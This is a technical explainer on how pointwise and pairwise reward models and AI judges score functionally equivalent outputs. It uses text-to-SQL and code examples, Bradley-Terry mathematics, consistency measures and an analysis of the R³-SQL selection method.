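# Pointwise and pairwise reward models on functionally equivalent outputs

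## What reward models score and what makes two outputs equivalent

A reward model is a program, usually a large neural network, that reads a request and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores to pick one answer out of many and to steer training. Most reward models score pointwise, reading each answer on its own. A known weakness of this method is that two answers that do exactly the same thing can get different scores because their wording differs, so a wrong answer can rank above a right one. A reward model can instead compare several answers at once, but comparison has its own inconsistencies.

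A small example comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in plain language into a database query. The question was how many non-carcinogenic molecules contain chlorine atoms. Two of the candidate queries, with aliases shortened and conditions reordered, look like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(atom.molecule_id)
FROM molecule JOIN atom USING (molecule_id)
WHERE label = '-' AND element = 'cl'

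SELECT COUNT(*) FROM atom
WHERE element = 'cl' AND molecule_id IN
  (SELECT molecule_id FROM molecule WHERE label = '-')
```

Both queries return 201. *R³-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pointwise reward model gave the upper query −3.86 and the lower one −5.03, where higher is better. These scores are for the queries' original wording, which matters because wording can affect the score. Both queries are wrong because they count chlorine atoms, while the question asks for molecules. A third query counts each molecule once and returns the correct answer, 71. It scored −4.88, between the two wrong queries, so a system that keeps the top-scoring query answers 201.

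Programs have the same problem. Renaming variables, or adding a comment or a function that nothing calls, doesn't change a program's behaviour. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that such edits change AI judges' verdicts on whether the program is correct.

### What the score is for

The two main uses of a reward model depend on its scores in different ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N candidates for one prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so only the top of the ranking matters. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Every score then has an effect, and if two equivalent answers score differently, training pushes the language model towards one wording for no functional reason. In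 *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) include a third use, filtering model-written training data, which is selection on a larger scale.

The score can come from a scalar reward model, a prompted AI judge or a checker. A scalar reward model is a language model in which a small linear layer replaces the part that predicts the next word. That layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one real number. A prompted AI judge is an ordinary language model that receives grading instructions and writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A checker runs the output and scores what happens, without assessing the text itself. In text-to-SQL training, for example, the usual checker runs the new query and a human-written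 reference query on the same database and gives 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*).

A checker that looks only at results always gives equivalent outputs equal scores, but it needs something to compare the results with. For code, someone has to supply tests. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that tests work only on self-contained programs, which are rare outside benchmarks. When a user asks a database a new question, no reference answer exists. The system can run every candidate query and find that two return 201 and one returns 71, but this does not show which number is right. To decide, developers use a scalar reward model or an AI judge, both of which read the text.

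### Alone, in pairs, or all together

Judging formats differ in what the judge reads at one time and in what comes out.

| Format | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | the prompt and one candidate | a number |
| Pairwise | the prompt and two candidates | the better candidate, or a tie |
| Listwise (joint) | the prompt and several candidates | a ranking, or a score for each |

A pointwise judge needs N calls to score N candidates. A pairwise judge needs N(N−1)/2 calls to compare every pair once, or 496 for 32 candidates, and twice as many to compare each pair in both orders. Judging all candidates jointly can take only one call. The model in *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes a written criterion, a prompt and a set of responses, and returns a score for each response and a ranking.

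The formats overlap somewhat. Han and colleagues treat pairwise judging as listwise judging with two candidates. Changing the prompt can also switch a prompted judge from one format to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had the same two models answer "A", "B" or "tie" in one set of trials and give a score from 1 to 10 in another.

A more serious confusion concerns training. Most scalar reward models learn from comparisons: people, or another model, look at two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. The standard way of turning such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

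$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns the difference $d$ into a probability between 0 and 1.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so a score of −3.86 has no meaning on its own. If the chlorine scores were Bradley-Terry scores, the gap of 1.16 between the two wrong queries would mean a 76% chance that a judge prefers the upper one. For two interchangeable queries, that chance should be 50%. The judge would prefer the correct query to the upper wrong one only 27% of the time.

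To fit the model, the training procedure adjusts the network so as to make

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

small on average, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer that the judge chose and $y_r$ the one it rejected. The network reads $x$ with $y_c$ and produces a number, then reads $x$ with $y_r$ and produces another, and the two meet only in the subtraction. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, prints the code, and it is just that: two separate calls and a difference. Once training is over, the second call is no longer needed, and the model scores one response at a time. The same goes for models that learn from rankings of more than two answers. Skywork-Reward, an open family of reward models in Liu and colleagues' survey, learned from as many as 26 million preference pairs and is pointwise in use.

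Training a reward model on pairs of outputs does not by itself make it a pairwise judge. Some models take in two candidates at once in both training and use, and Paul and colleagues reserve the name "pairwise reward model" for these. Evidence that comparison helps a judge that sees both candidates may not apply to a model that only learned from comparisons, and vice versa.

### Equivalent according to which check?

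Two outputs are functionally equivalent when they give the same checked result although their text differs. The checked result might be the rows that a query returns on a particular database, the behaviour of a program on a set of unit tests, or the final answer to a mathematics problem. All candidates for one prompt that share a checked result form an equivalence group, so the two chlorine queries that return 201 form one group and the query that returns 71 forms another. Whatever does not affect the result is surface form, which can vary widely in SQL. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) lists join syntax, aliases, date handling and existence checks among the ways in which equivalent queries can differ.

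The judgment of equivalence then depends on how good the check is. The common check for text-to-SQL compares the sets of rows that two queries return on a single test database, and two different queries can return the same rows by luck. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two queries meant to count certain male patients, both of which return 2. One counts examinations and the other counts patients, but the results match because no patient in the test database who fits the question has two matching examinations. No procedure can decide in general whether two queries agree on every possible database, so SpotIt searches for a small database on which they differ. With this stricter check, the measured accuracy of ten text-to-SQL systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. When a generated query and the reference disagreed, however, the reference was often the wrong one, so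 the systems' errors explain only part of the drop.

An older remedy that takes less work is to use more databases. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) generated many random databases and kept a small set that exercises the different parts of the reference query. A wrong query is then less likely to match the reference query's results by chance, but this can still happen.

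Queries that are not equivalent return the same result by chance often enough to matter in training. Zhu and colleagues trained a language model with result matching as the reward, then ran an equivalence verifier on the queries that were rewarded. On average, the verifier showed that 32.8% of them were not equivalent to the reference query, and this share did not shrink as the model improved. In one case, the reference query averaged order totals while the model's query averaged the prices of single items. The results matched because the customer's orders each contained one item.

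Unit tests have the same limit. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that should copy one list into another but instead makes both names point to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. The program passes all 16 selected tests but fails 4 of the 8 reference tests, because only the reference tests copy, then update, then query. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that one coding agent found 589 verified buggy programs among 20,375 submissions that official test suites had accepted, and that five agents together found at least 906. In mathematics, a check on the final answer accepts any solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

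Equivalence therefore depends on the check used, and a stricter check can split a group. But it would not split the two queries that return 201, because they return the same result on every database whose molecule table lists each molecule once.

Han and colleagues call the failure in the chlorine example functional inconsistency. Their definition has two parts. Members of one equivalence group receive different scores, and an incorrect variant ranks above a correct query. The parts are worth separating because score differences within a group do not harm selection if every wrong query ranks below the best correct one, but in reinforcement learning those differences alone change what the model learns.

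### When unequal scores are right

Sometimes equivalent outputs deserve different scores. Paul and colleagues' models judge code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Two programs that pass the same tests can differ on any of the last four, and a reviewer who cares about those criteria should not score the programs equally. The right score also depends on the purpose. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot, which should give brief answers, and a research assistant, which should give detailed ones.

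Another reason is that the check can be weak. If one query answers the question and another returns the same result by coincidence, the check puts them in the same group. A judge that reads the text and scores the second one lower has detected a difference the check missed. Han and colleagues' system returns the member of the winning group that a pointwise model ranks highest, in the hope that coincidental matches rank lower.

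None of this justifies the chlorine scores if correctness is the criterion. Readability could justify preferring one correct query to another, but not ranking a wrong query above a right one. In practice, the criteria get mixed. Han and colleagues instruct their pairwise ranker to weigh clarity, efficiency and best practice, and in the same prompt tell it that one of the two queries is correct and the other is not.

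### Four properties called consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least four properties, and a judge can have some of them without the others. One is that all outputs in an equivalence group get the same score, which fails in the chlorine example. For a pairwise judge, which gives no scores, the corresponding property is that replacing a candidate with an equivalent one should not change its wins and losses against the other candidates.

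A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when asked the identical question again. Scalar reward models generally are, because the same text through the same network gives the same number, so the two wrong queries would score −3.86 and −5.03 again. AI judges that sample their wording don't always repeat their verdicts. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses, 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The protocol shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so part of that figure may come from order rather than chance.

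A verdict should also stay the same when the two candidates are swapped. When it changes, the usual cause is position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first (or second). Verdicts on several candidates should also contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found at least one three-way cycle in 33% to 67% of the documents on which they tested AI judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures order effects by the average disagreement between the two orders, and cycles by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

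Pointwise scoring rates each candidate separately, so the order of the candidates cannot affect their scores, and ranking them by score cannot produce cycles. A scalar reward model therefore has three of the four properties nearly automatically but lacks the one at issue in the chlorine example, while a pairwise judge can lack all four.

None of these four measures is a measure of accuracy, since a model that gave every answer a score of zero would do perfectly on all of them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports less extreme cases among 21 AI judges. Two had a repeatability above 0.95, but their choices were still more than ten percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be right only as often as the better answer came first.

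## Why separate scores can differ for equivalent outputs: the mathematics

A reward model's score for a query reflects more than the query's result. It also depends on the query's wording and on the question, since a model may score generally high on one question and generally low on another. Writing the score as a sum of three terms makes it easier to see which of them comparison removes. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ in the equivalence group $g$,

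$$r(x,y) = b(x) + q(x,g) + h(x,y)$$

The prompt term $b(x)$ is the average score of all candidates for the prompt. The result term $q(x,g)$ is the group's average score minus $b(x)$. The surface term $h(x,y)$ is the output's score minus its group's average. Any set of scores can be split this way, regardless of how the model works. Members of a group get equal scores exactly when all their surface terms are zero.

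If the three chlorine queries were the whole pool, the terms would be as follows.

| Query | Score | Prompt term | Result term | Surface term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a join | −3.86 | −4.59 | +0.145 | +0.585 |
| Wrong, with a subquery | −5.03 | −4.59 | +0.145 | −0.585 |
| Correct | −4.88 | −4.59 | −0.290 | 0 |

In the wrong group, the surface term is four times the size of the result term. But the wrong group also has the higher result term, so averaging the scores within each group would still select 201. It's hard to say how much wording contributed to that, because the correct query is alone in its group. Its surface term is zero by definition, but another wording of it might have scored −4 or −6.

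*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured part of this split. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, and differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores. Only the other 26% could affect which response ranked first. That share combines the result term and the surface term, which can't be separated here because ordinary chatbot responses have no checked result. *RRM* (2024) gives further evidence that reward models respond to surface form. It reports that standard training has trouble separating preferences that depend on the prompt from artifacts such as length and format. Training data designed to remove the artifacts raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of preference pairs, from 80.6% to 84.2%.

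### What the pairwise loss cancels

Bradley-Terry training uses scores only through the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \big[q(x,g_c) - q(x,g_r)\big] + \big[h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big]$$

The prompt term occurs in both scores, so it cancels out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves the general result that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves the likelihood of the preference data unchanged. The surface terms remain because they depend on the answers.

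For two equivalent outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, the result term cancels as well, which leaves

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)$$

So the subtraction removes a term that cannot affect how candidates for the same prompt are ranked, but it keeps the surface term, which causes functional inconsistency. Whether training shrinks that term depends on the labels.

### What the labels leave open

When a checker supplies the labels, each training pair usually contains one correct and one incorrect output. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model this way for programs that solve optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest diet that meets certain requirements. They ran each program, compared its answer with the known optimum, and collected 8,254 pairs of a correct and an incorrect program from 3,000 problems. The loss therefore never directly compared the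 scores of two correct programs.

Suppose that two correct programs score 10 and 14 and an incorrect one scores 0. Pairing each correct program with the incorrect one gives losses of about 0.00005 and 0.000001, both almost zero, although the correct programs' scores are four points apart. Lowering the 14 to 10 would slightly increase the loss. Training does tend to narrow the gap indirectly, because each step raises the lower of the two correct scores more. If the correct programs scored only 1 and 3 points above the incorrect one, the increases would be in a ratio of roughly 0.27 to 0.05. But this effect fades once both programs score well above the incorrect one.

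On the training problems a spread like this does no harm, since every correct program is still on top. The harm comes on new problems, where the model is less sure what is correct and falls back on whatever predicted correctness in training. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can't tell which of two queries is right, but that one uses a join and the other a subquery, and that the join was right in 70% of such training pairs. The loss is then lowest when the join scores higher by

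$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Two equivalent queries for a new question, one with a join and one with a subquery, would also score 0.85 apart. The optimiser worked correctly, and it learned a surface term because surface form was informative on average. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that even without such a real correlation, limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward function from incorrect ones that fit the data equally well.

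Surface form can affect the scores more directly through human labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states an assumption under which annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer and picks the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. If most annotators like commented code, the distribution for a commented and an uncommented program is centred on some positive number $\delta$. If the two programs are equally good, the fitted gap between their scores is then $\delta$, which cannot be separated from a difference in quality using the loss.

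Zhou and colleagues argue that pairwise training, which pairs each correct program with several incorrect ones, makes the model less likely to fit surface patterns than training on single programs labelled 1 or 0. They did not test the two kinds of training against each other. Their method of making incorrect programs probably matters more. They took correct programs and changed one thing in each, for example by reversing an inequality or deleting a constraint. When a training pair contains a correct program and its altered copy, the surface terms nearly cancel and only the result can explain the label. But the procedure draws each pair's correct and incorrect programs from separate pools, so a program may not be paired with its own altered copy.

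Zhou and colleagues left a program unchanged and edited the problem so that food quantities no longer had to be whole numbers. The program's score fell from 0.72 to 0.41, as it should, which is good evidence that the score depends on the meaning of the problem. A test of the surface term would instead keep the problem fixed and rewrite the program without changing what it does.

Developers can constrain the surface term by adding pairs of equivalent outputs labelled as ties. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

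$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

and it is lowest at $d = 0$. Methods that penalise score differences between paraphrases work on the same principle. In both cases, someone has to supply the information that the outputs are equivalent, which a correct-versus-incorrect label doesn't contain.

### Learning from ratings or from their differences

Some developers convert numerical ratings into pairs before training, with mixed results. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically when this helps. The data consist of $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ rated responses each, or $N = N_x N_a$ ratings in all. Value regression fits a function to the ratings, while value-difference regression fits the same kind of function to the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Both methods produce a pointwise model and differ only in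 how they train it.

The analysis rests on one assumption about the true reward:

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x)$$

The learner can represent the function $f^*$. The nuisance $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt, however complicated, but it cannot depend on the response. For example, $b^*$ could be high for a prompt on which every response gets a high rating.

An invented example shows how the nuisance misleads value regression. Good responses earn 11 and poor ones 10, and the learner can choose between only two functions. The first predicts 1 for good responses and 0 for poor ones, and the second predicts 9 for good and 10 for poor. Value regression selects the second because its predictions are closer to the ratings, so it scores poor responses above good ones. Value-difference regression selects the first because it predicts the correct difference of 1.

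For a learner that chooses among a finite number $K$ of functions, Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the squared error in predicted rewards, after subtracting each prompt's average. This error matters for selection because the subtraction keeps the gaps between responses. With some constant factors left out, the bounds are

$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

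$$\text{value-difference regression:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

Here $F$ is the largest value that any of the functions takes, $R$ is the largest possible rating, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that the noise in the ratings can have, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The term $\varepsilon$ is the smallest mean squared error that any available function has on the true rewards. It does not shrink with more data, and under the assumption it comes entirely from the nuisance. Taking differences removes $\varepsilon$ and divides $FR$ by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. With 800 prompts and 512 responses to each, the divisor is 409,600 instead of 800.

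A lower upper bound on error does not prove a lower error, so Lee and colleagues also construct a problem on which the methods perform differently. With high probability, value regression keeps choosing badly no matter how many prompts it is trained on, while the probability that value-difference regression chooses perfectly approaches one exponentially fast as prompts are added.

For linear functions, which are weighted sums of features, neither value regression nor value-difference regression is always better. Differencing still removes the error that comes from the nuisance, but it can waste data. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a single feature has the value 2 for a small share $p$ of responses and 1 for the rest. Every rating helps value regression estimate the feature's weight. A pair helps value-difference regression only if the two responses have different feature values,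 which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, or about 2% when $p$ is 1%. Value-difference regression then has a larger variance, so value regression does better if the nuisance is small.

Their simulations show the same trade-off. Without a nuisance, value regression made better choices in every simulated problem where both kinds of response occurred. As the nuisance grew, using differences became better. They also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its own responses, using ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, using differences led to significantly better choices under all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the loss from imperfect choices by 10% to 24%.

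None of this applies to surface form, because surface form depends on the response. If equivalent outputs get different ratings in the training data, the difference is part of $f^*$, and value-difference regression learns it. If the available functions cannot express it, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiment with language-model responses, the ratings came from scalar reward models, so a scorer that matched them perfectly would also have copied their surface terms. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the assumption holds for language models and whether the same trade-off arises with the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model.

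### Showing the judge both outputs

A judge that reads two queries together can detect that they do the same thing without determining whether either is correct. Renamed aliases and reordered conditions, for example, are easy to detect side by side. A scalar reward model can't make this comparison because it scores each query separately. It can still give equivalent queries equal scores, but it has to compute the same number from different texts.

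A joint judge doesn't have to use this possibility, though. If the instructions demand a winner, the judge has to name one even for two identical queries. The two judges that Yagubyan tested kept naming winners although their scores for the responses differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Even a judge that is allowed to declare ties may rarely do so. GPT-5 declared a tie in 3.9% of Landesberg's 7,000 pairs when asked to compare the responses, though its separate scores tied in 59.8%. Most of those pairs were probably not equivalent, so the low rate is not an error in itself.

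Ties can also be inconsistent with a judge's other verdicts. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that declare A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer one of A and C to the other. These verdicts can't be used to sort outputs into consistent equivalence groups, even if each verdict looks sensible by itself. In text-to-SQL, Han and colleagues say that functional inconsistency persists in systems that compare queries without first grouping them by result.

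### Do separate scores lack a common scale?

A common argument for pairwise comparison is that separate scores have no shared scale. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *V1*, which presents a method by which a language model picks the best of its own solutions. They write that the hidden scores in models such as Bradley-Terry are determined only up to a monotonic transformation (one that preserves order), so absolute scores are not globally comparable.

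The indeterminacy is smaller for Bradley-Terry scores. The model ties the gap between two scores to a probability, so changing the gaps would change the predicted preferences. If all comparisons are within prompts, only one additive constant per prompt remains free. Adding 100 to the chlorine scores gives 96.14, 94.97 and 95.12, and the join query still scores highest. Even a strictly increasing transformation would preserve the order, provided that it applied to all three queries. The missing scale therefore cannot explain why a scalar reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one for the same prompt.

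A prompt-specific offset does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of being correct, and that uses such as routing need a separate calibration step. Zhou and colleagues' system accepts a program immediately if its score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, is above 0.6, and otherwise starts a computationally intensive search. The training loss compared programs only within a problem, so 0.6 need not mean the same thing on different problems. Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation problems, which helps on average but cannot correct an offset that varies between problems.

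The argument is stronger for prompted AI judges, such as the ones Singh and colleagues use. A judge that generates text may be strict in one call and lenient in the next. If each call adds its own random shift $e$ to the score, the difference between two separately scored candidates is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + e_1 - e_2$$

and the shifts can reverse the order. When one call scores both candidates, they share a shift, which cancels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings of a single response change with the random seed and crowd together near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a strictly higher rating only 50.1% of the time, with ties counting as failures. InternLM2.5 20B managed 16.9%.

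Random shifts are a different problem from functional inconsistency. They give different scores to two copies of the same text. Averaging over many calls removes them, but it doesn't remove a surface term. It also doesn't remove a shift that depends on the text being scored, for example if the judge is stricter with long queries. That shift occurs in every call with the same query, and it is part of $h$ in the equation.

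A shared scale can give a real advantage without improving the ranking. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of AI reviews, found that comparing papers worked better than rating them separately because of where the scores fell, not because it ordered the papers better. The advantage disappeared when each method was evaluated at its own base rate.

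### Could unequal scores be reasonable?

One defence of pointwise scoring is that a score may be the judge's estimate of the probability that an output is correct. A judge that cannot run two queries or tell that they are equivalent may have good reason to score them differently. If queries with joins are correct more often, it should score the query with the join higher until it has more information. Given two long proofs of a theorem, people likewise have more confidence in the one that is easier to check.

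The reading even fits the Bradley-Terry model. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the judge's credences that two outputs are correct, and suppose that the correctness of one is independent of the correctness of the other. If exactly one is correct, the probability that it is the first is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)$$

If a model is trained on correct-versus-incorrect pairs, its scores can be read as log-odds of correctness, up to a constant for each prompt. But equivalent outputs are either both correct or both incorrect, so the independence assumption fails, and the case the formula describes, in which only one is correct, never occurs.

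Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, reject unequal credences for this reason. They define credence on groups of equivalent answers, so rewording an answer cannot change its credence. When they asked a language model how confident it was in its own answers to factual questions, its confidence varied widely between answers with the same meaning. Its confidences in rival answers should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 5.06 on average and was often several times too large. Measuring confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word "True" did little better.

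Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and calculating the share that fell into the same group, so every answer in a group has the same confidence. This measure was also better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. It scored 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for the probability of "True", where 0.5 is chance.

The credence defence is stronger when the equivalence is harder to see. It is weak for short factual answers, where a competent reader recognises a rewording at once, and more plausible for long SQL queries, since no procedure can recognise all equivalent ones. But it no longer applies once the system has run the queries. If the system knows that both chlorine queries return 201, it has only one proposition to assess, that 201 is the right answer, and holding two different credences in it is incoherent. The defence also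 doesn't justify adopting the higher credence, which is what best-of-N selection does.

### How a large group gains from its size

Taking the highest score favours groups with many members, because each variant is another chance of a high surface term. Suppose, for illustration, that scores within each group are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The correct group has 2 members and a mean score of 1.0. A wrong group has 10 members and a mean of 0.5, so the judge rates the correct result higher on average.

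The expected maximum of 2 draws from a standard normal distribution is 0.56, and that of 10 draws is 1.54. The expected top scores are therefore

$$1.0 + 0.56 = 1.56 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 1.54 = 2.04$$

and best-of-N selection returns the wrong answer about 68% of the time. A wrong group of 5 is already large enough to have the higher expected top score. The effect grows slowly after that, since the expected maximum of $m$ such draws is never more than $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

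Assuming that scores are independent exaggerates the problem, because real variants of a query share much of their wording. If the scores within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the expected top scores would be about 1.40 for the correct group and 1.59 for the wrong one. The gap would be smaller, but the wrong group would still have the higher expected top score.

If the scores are independent, averaging them within each group and choosing the group with the highest average would pick the correct answer about 74% of the time. Choosing the largest group would always pick the wrong answer, a weakness that Han and colleagues also note in existing text-to-SQL systems. Grouping lets a system treat equivalent outputs alike, but the system still needs a sensible way to score the groups.

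A tournament of pairwise comparisons would not help if the judge's verdicts were based on the same scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the candidate with the highest score also has the most expected wins, so a variant from the wrong group that got the highest score by luck would tend to win the tournament too. Comparing candidates improves the choice only if seeing two together changes how the judge assesses them, by making a real difference in their results easier to see or a difference in wording easier to ignore.

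## Text-to-SQL: scores for queries that return the same result

Text-to-SQL is convenient for studying functional inconsistency because a system can run every candidate query and see which ones return the same rows. R³-SQL, a system by Han and colleagues, groups queries by result and compares the groups with a pairwise judge. It answers more questions correctly than the pointwise and pairwise methods they tested alongside it. But it differs from those methods in several ways, and removing the inconsistency explains only a small part of the gain.

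Their main test uses the development set of the BIRD benchmark, which has 1,534 questions about realistic databases, each with a human-written reference query. For every question, a text-to-SQL model with 32 billion parameters writes 32 candidate queries, and a selection method selects one. Execution accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the selected query gives the same result as the reference query.

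Two earlier systems serve as baselines, the pointwise Contextual-SQL and the pairwise CHASE-SQL. Agrawal and Nguyen, in *Open-Sourcing the Best Local Text-to-SQL System*, trained Contextual-SQL's scorer to pick the one correct query in each set of 16. Like training on correct-versus-incorrect pairs, this task does not require the scorer to give equivalent queries equal scores. Pourreza, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CHASE-SQL*, had a judge compare the candidates two at a time, in both orders, and returned the one with the most wins. Han and colleagues ran both selection methods with their own rankers, a pointwise one with 32 billion parameters and a pairwise one with 7 billion, so the methods differ only in how they use the rankers' outputs.

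### How R³-SQL chooses a query

R³-SQL first runs all the candidates and puts those with identical results in one group. The pairwise ranker then compares queries from different groups. It reads the database schema, the question, both queries and both results, writes out some reasoning, and answers "A" or "B". The share of votes that group $g_i$ wins against group $g_j$ is

$$P(g_i \succ g_j) = \frac{1}{|g_i|\,|g_j|}\sum_{s \in g_i}\sum_{t \in g_j} v(s,t)$$

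where $v(s,t)$ is 1 if the ranker prefers $s$ to $t$ and 0 otherwise. A group gets one point for each rival against which its share reaches a threshold.

Han and colleagues call these points decisive wins, but they set the threshold at 0.05, so a group needs only 5% of the votes to get a point. Both groups in a pair usually get one, and a group gets none only when almost all the votes go against it. Accuracy was highest at very low thresholds and fell as the threshold rose. Their explanation is that votes between two wrong groups are mostly noise, and that counting them in detail can rank a wrong group above the correct one.

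Ties are therefore common, and the system breaks them with a score equal to each group's size divided by the best pointwise rank among its members. It then compares the two leading groups, and the first-placed group wins if it has more than half of the votes between them. The system returns the member of the winning group with the best pointwise rank.

An invented example shows the steps together.

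| Group | Size | Best pointwise rank | Tie-break score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| B (correct) | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| C (wrong) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose B wins 70% of the votes against A and 97% against C, and A wins 60% against C. A and B both reach the threshold against both rivals and get two points each. C reaches it only against A. The tie-break puts A ahead of B, but A gets 30% of the votes in the final, so the system returns a query from B.

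When there are only two groups, both reach the final and the pairwise votes decide the winner. This may be common. *Replacing Training with Memory* (Jeong, Yoon et al., 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with R³-SQL, reports an average of about two groups per question with eight sampled candidates.

R³-SQL can also replace the candidates. Before the ranking, another language model judges whether the 32 queries are likely to include a correct one. If not, the generator writes 1,024 new queries and the pointwise ranker keeps its top 32. This happened for 37% of the questions. This step contributes to the headline accuracy but is unrelated to functional inconsistency.

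### Equal scores within a group, and the same wrong choice

Han and colleagues converted the scores to z-scores (distances from the mean in standard deviations) and measured inconsistency as the variance among queries with the same result. The variance was 0.857 for the pointwise ranker and 0 for R³-SQL, by design, because R³-SQL gives each group of such queries a single score.

The 0.857 is high, since z-scores have an overall variance of 1, but it doesn't measure harm. If nearly all the candidates for a question return the same result, nearly all the variance in their scores must fall within one group, and it hardly matters which candidate the system returns.

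A variance of zero doesn't necessarily mean better choices. The simplest way to reach it is to give each group the highest score among its members, but the system then picks the same query as it would without grouping, because the highest-scoring group always contains the top-scoring query. Giving each group the mean of its members' scores can change the choice, but in Han and colleagues' test this lowered accuracy from 73.14% to 71.90%. They suggest that weak members dilute the score of the strongest one. Averaging works well when the differences within a group are independent noise, which evidently wasn't true of these scores.

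The two failures that Han and colleagues print show the same thing on a small scale. In the chlorine question, two wrong queries return 201 and the correct one returns 71. The other question asks which gas station has the highest revenue. Two wrong queries multiply the amount by the price in each transaction, sum the products for each station and return station 3250. They differ in that one also joins the gas station table. The correct query sums only the amounts and returns station 4347. The pointwise ranker gave the wrong queries −5.36 and −6.11 and the correct one −5.81, so the correct query again ranks between two equivalent wrong ones.

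If the three printed queries were the whole pool for each question, the groups would compare as follows.

| Measure | Chlorine, wrong | Chlorine, correct | Gas station, wrong | Gas station, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest score | −3.86 | −4.88 | −5.36 | −5.81 |
| Mean score | −4.44 | −4.88 | −5.74 | −5.81 |
| R³-SQL's tie-break score | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

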